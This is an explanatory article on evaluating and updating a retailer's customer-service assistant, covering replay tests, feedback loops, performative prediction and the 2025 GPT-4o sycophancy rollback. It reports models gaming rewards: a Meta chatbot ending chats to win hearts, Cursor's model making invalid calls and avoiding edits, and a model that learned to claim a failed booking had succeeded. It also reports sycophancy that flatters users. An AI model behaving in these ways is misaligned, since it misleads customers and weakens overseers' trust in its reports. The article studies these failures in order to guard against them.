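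In a staged release, each customer should stay on one version, so that nobody switches in the middle of a problem. If managers check the results every day and may stop the trial at any point, they need a sequential test. Each stage should last long enough for unusual situations to occur and include enough conversations from small but important groups. If customers ask 200 questions about allergens a day, for example, a 1% release would include only about two of them.

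### Replaying past conversations

Replay can find some faults before any customer sees the new version. The retailer can have the new version continue the retailer's past conversations, using the method behind OpenAI's pre-release forecasts, described earlier. It should also rerun the old version, because some answers will change by chance. Both versions need the documents and order details from the original date, and neither should be able to issue a real refund.

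Suppose the two versions answer the same 2,000 questions. The new one gets 50 wrong that the old one got right, and gets 25 right that the old one got wrong. The square-root test used earlier for changed answers gives 25 ÷ √75, or 2.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If 2,000 new customers had used each version instead, a difference of 25 failures would be less convincing, because one group might have asked harder questions. The retailer should include extra conversations about allergens and other dangerous subjects, and report those results separately.

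A replay may leave out the conditions that cause a fault. If it sends stored messages one after another, it won't reproduce the hour-long pause that triggered Anthropic's second bug, so the retailer should store the time between messages and simulate long gaps. Replay also can't show how a customer would respond to a different reply. A replay could have measured how much less capable Claude Code became at medium effort, but only users of the new default could say whether the extra speed was worth it.

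## Using feedback without distorting the system

A retailer that uses ratings to compare two versions of its assistant may also use them to train the next version. The ratings then both measure and shape the assistant, which creates a feedback loop. Such loops can form through the model's training, its users' habits or the decisions of the team that runs it.

### Three kinds of loop

In a training loop, customers rate replies, the company rewards the model for producing more of what they liked, and customers then rate the new replies. The model learns whatever tends to accompany a good rating, whether or not it helped anyone. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained a model at Meta to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart from the user, then used its predictions as a reward alongside helpfulness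 and safety.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the chatbot version trained hardest to earn heart reactions received 28% more of them than a version trained without that reward. But its helpfulness score from a separate model fell by 16%, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People often give a heart as they finish a chat, so messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. After training, the chatbot sometimes ended conversations that users had not finished. Only about one message in 1,000 had originally received a heart, so reactions to a small minority of messages changed the replies everyone got. An early sign of this kind of training loop is a stylistic habit, such as compliments or farewells, that becomes more common as ratings rise.

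Users can adapt to a system, which changes the feedback data even if the model stays the same. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the facts. Some stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. Their complaints about flattery would probably stop too, even though nobody had fixed the problem.

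Replies that users rate highly can also affect other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who read a sycophantic reply about a personal conflict rated it higher than others rated a non-sycophantic one, and said they were more likely to use the AI again. They were also more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the research included 2,405 participants in three experiments, and telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not weaken the effect.

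An early sign of a user loop is that returning customers start to behave differently from new customers using the same version. For example, they might stop asking the retailer's assistant about refunds and phone the shop instead.

In a team loop, staff choose changes that improve the measure their managers watch, so the loop can occur without any model training. For instance, a target for conversations that end without a human agent would reward a designer for making the option to reach an agent harder to find. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An early sign is that the targeted measure improves while a related outcome gets worse, such as when fewer chats reach a human agent but more customers phone.

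### Performative prediction

Machine learning traditionally assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data. Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption in their 2020 theory of performative prediction, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction* (2023).

A model has adjustable settings, θ. Deploying it produces a distribution of data, D(θ), which may differ from the data that another model would produce. The risk of a model on any distribution D is its average loss, or error:

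Risk(θ, D) = average of loss(θ; *z*) over examples *z* drawn from D

The performative risk is the model's risk on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Because θ appears twice, a company can reduce this risk in two ways. It can fit the model better to its current customers, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or it can change the customers' behaviour so that the model makes smaller errors, which they call steering.

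The usual response to changing data is to retrain. Each new model is the best one for the data that the previous model produced:

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₖ))

Suppose the retailer's assistant forecasts the waiting time on the phone line, and a long forecast discourages people from calling, so that the actual wait in minutes is 18 − 0.5 × forecast. A forecast of 4 minutes leads to a wait of 16. If the retailer updates the forecast to 16, the wait falls to 10, and a forecast of 10 leads to a wait of 13. Repeated updates bring the forecast to 12 minutes, where it matches the actual wait. If customers reacted three times as strongly, so that the wait was 30 − 1.5 × forecast, a forecast of 12 would still be correct, but retraining would move the forecast further from 12 each time. Starting from 10, it would go to 15, 7.5 and then 18.75.

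Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how steeply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how much a change in the data alters the slope of the loss. With squared error in the phone example, γ/β is 1, while ε is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. The proof requires a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which large language models don't have, so the theorem doesn't apply to the retailer's assistant.

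A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from deploying it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower risk after its own deployment. A stable model may be far from optimal, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. Suppose customers who dislike flattery stop using the chat. The remaining customers rate flattery highly, so retraining on their ratings keeps the model flattering. The ratings can't show that a plainer assistant would have served more people, because the customers who would have preferred it have left.

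*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against equating the theory with Goodhart's law. D(θ) can describe any change that deployment causes in the data, including the change in phone calls, where nobody was trying to meet a target.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update whose flattery spread on social media is the best-documented case of user feedback helping to distort a widely used AI system. After initial training, a model like GPT-4o goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

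Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

Most of the evidence before release was favourable. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Users also liked the new model in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that staff called this version HH. Four employees said that users were also more likely to return to it daily.

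Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable figures, and it released the update.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, the company overruled a warning because of the A/B results.

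OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and complaints began almost immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious problems, including replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

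The rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. The company kept GG to preserve that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG could therefore show only how much more sycophantic HH was.

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Its fuller account of May 2 promised several changes to the launch process:

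- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, could block a release even if the A/B tests looked good.
- Launch checks would include tests for sycophancy, and hands-on testing would count for more.
- Volunteers would be able to try some versions early.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### What has happened since

OpenAI next tried to remove the problem through training. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use and used the scores as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average score on a fixed test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

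These results are encouraging, but sycophancy scores were both the training reward and the measure of success. OpenAI doesn't say whether a different grader produced the test scores. If the same grader was used for both, part of the improvement could come from the model learning that grader's preferences.

Outside tests had similar results. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, though levels of both were still substantial. It also found large differences between the chat website and the programming interface that automated tests normally use, so the retailer should run its own tests through the chat window that customers see.

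OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. A year later, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had retired GPT-4o and that independent researchers had found later models safer. At least 13 lawsuits alleged harm from GPT-4o, but the reported cases don't by themselves establish that the chatbot caused it.

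The pressure to optimise usage has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That may often be true, but HH had also done better on return visits.

Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better-liked of two answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

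This doesn't rule out the new reward as a cause in OpenAI's case. The open models learned from fixed sets of preferences, not from live users' ratings, and OpenAI says the ratings weakened a restraint, so the tendency may already have been there. But it does mean that the retailer can't avoid sycophancy simply by choosing a model that wasn't trained on user ratings.

### How approval can rise as answers get worse

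An invented example shows why an A/B test can favour a worse assistant. In 20% of the retailer's conversations, the customer is mistaken about something, such as a return deadline. Of these customers, 85% approve of the reply if the assistant agrees with them, and 60% approve if it corrects them. In all other conversations, 80% approve. An update then raises the share of mistaken customers the assistant agrees with from 30% to 90%.

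| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among mistaken customers | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| Approval among other customers | 80% | 80% |
| Overall approval | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| Wrong answers from this cause, as a share of all conversations | 6% | 18% |

Before the update, for example, overall approval is 0.2 × (0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 60%) + 0.8 × 80%, or 77.5%. Each additional percentage point of approval comes with a four-point increase in the share of all conversations that get wrong answers. At 100,000 conversations a day, the update adds 12,000 wrong answers a day.

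Collecting more ratings would only make the retailer more confident in the wrong decision. With 5,000 ratings for each version from randomly chosen customers, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.6 points, so the retailer would correctly conclude that the three-point gain is real. Looking only at the mistaken customers would make the update seem even better, because their approval rises by 15 points.

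Asking customers again later could reverse the result. Suppose that after 60 days, shops have refused many of the returns, and only 20% of the customers whose mistakes the assistant confirmed still approve. If everyone else's opinion stays the same, overall approval is 73.6% for the old version and 68.8% for the new one. The old version has higher approval whenever later approval of the agreeing replies is below 60%, the approval rate for corrections.

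### Safeguards and what they cost

The retailer should keep at least one measure out of both training and staff targets. A good candidate is the share of randomly sampled replies that reviewers judge to contradict the current policy. This means paying people to label conversations without using those labels to improve the model.

Even a measure that nobody trains on can become a target if the team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and each one's score has a standard error of one percentage point. On average, the version with the best score will look about 1.9 points better than it is. The retailer should therefore check the winner on a fresh sample.

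Han and colleagues found that, across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the predicted number of hearts correlated strongly with the change in live use (0.95). But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly for hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well the prediction works once it is also the training reward.

A comparison group helps reveal slow changes. For several months, the retailer could keep a random 1% of customers on a version not tuned on feedback, with the same current documents as everyone else. Suppose the rise in agreement from 30% to 90% happens over five updates, each adding only 0.6 points to approval and 2.4 points to wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, reviewers would need to read about 1,800 conversations from each version. After all five updates, 150 from each would usually be enough to see the difference. However, the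 comparison group misses any real improvements, and engineers have to maintain an old version. If that version has a dangerous fault, the retailer must move those customers off it and lose the comparison.

Delayed outcomes, such as refused returns, matter most where customers can't see what the assistant has done. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users. In one task, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. The experiment can't show how often this would happen with real users, but something similar could happen at a retailer whose agent issues refunds, because customers can give a thumbs up within seconds and not notice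 until days later that the money is missing.

Waiting for outcomes slows development. The shop refused the coat 33 days after the chat, and a retailer that updated its assistant weekly would have released four more versions by then. Outcomes can also become bad targets. If the retailer rewarded the assistant for having few refused returns, training might teach it to discourage customers from returning anything. Something similar happened in the booking experiment, where the model sometimes questioned whether the user should travel at all.

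Agreement and correctness need separate tests, because an assistant that contradicts everyone would pass a test that only checks whether it agrees too readily. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing users' influence on a model can make it less reliable if the model also stops accepting valid corrections. The retailer could ask the assistant the same questions in two sets of 100 cases, with a false customer claim in one set and a true claim in the other. The results below are invented.

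| Assistant | Accepts false claims | Accepts true claims | Errors in 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too agreeable | 90 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 92 |
| Selective | 10 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 15 |
| Too stubborn | 5 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 50 |

The stubborn assistant accepts the fewest false claims but makes more than three times as many errors as the selective one. Someone has to write these cases and revise them whenever the policy changes.

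The tests should also include different kinds of customer. When only 2% of the simulated users in the 2024 experiments were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

### The case for training on feedback

The retailer might decide never to train on feedback because of these risks, but the alternatives also have faults. Han and colleagues point out that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not want what real users want. Simulated users also introduce errors. OpenAI still considers ratings useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

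The coding company Cursor makes the strongest practical case for training on user feedback. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its programming model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours, after checking for regressions. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and because the measures are close to the ones Cursor trains on, they are weaker evidence than an independent check of the code would be.

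Cursor also found its model exploiting the rewards. At first, the company discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward.

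Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to play on real users, because they are trying to get something done. This is plausible for programmers, who can run the code and see it fail, but much less plausible for a customer who asks about a returns policy because she doesn't know it. Feedback is therefore safest as a training signal for things users can judge at the time, such as whether a reply was clear or answered the question they meant.

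On factual questions, the retailer can give its own records priority over ratings. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. The retailer could similarly count a thumbs up only if the reply has passed the check against the current policy. In the invented example, agreeing with a mistaken customer about a deadline would then earn no reward, even if the customer liked the reply. False statements could still earn a reward on subjects the retailer has no records about, so it should leave ratings of replies on those subjects out of training.
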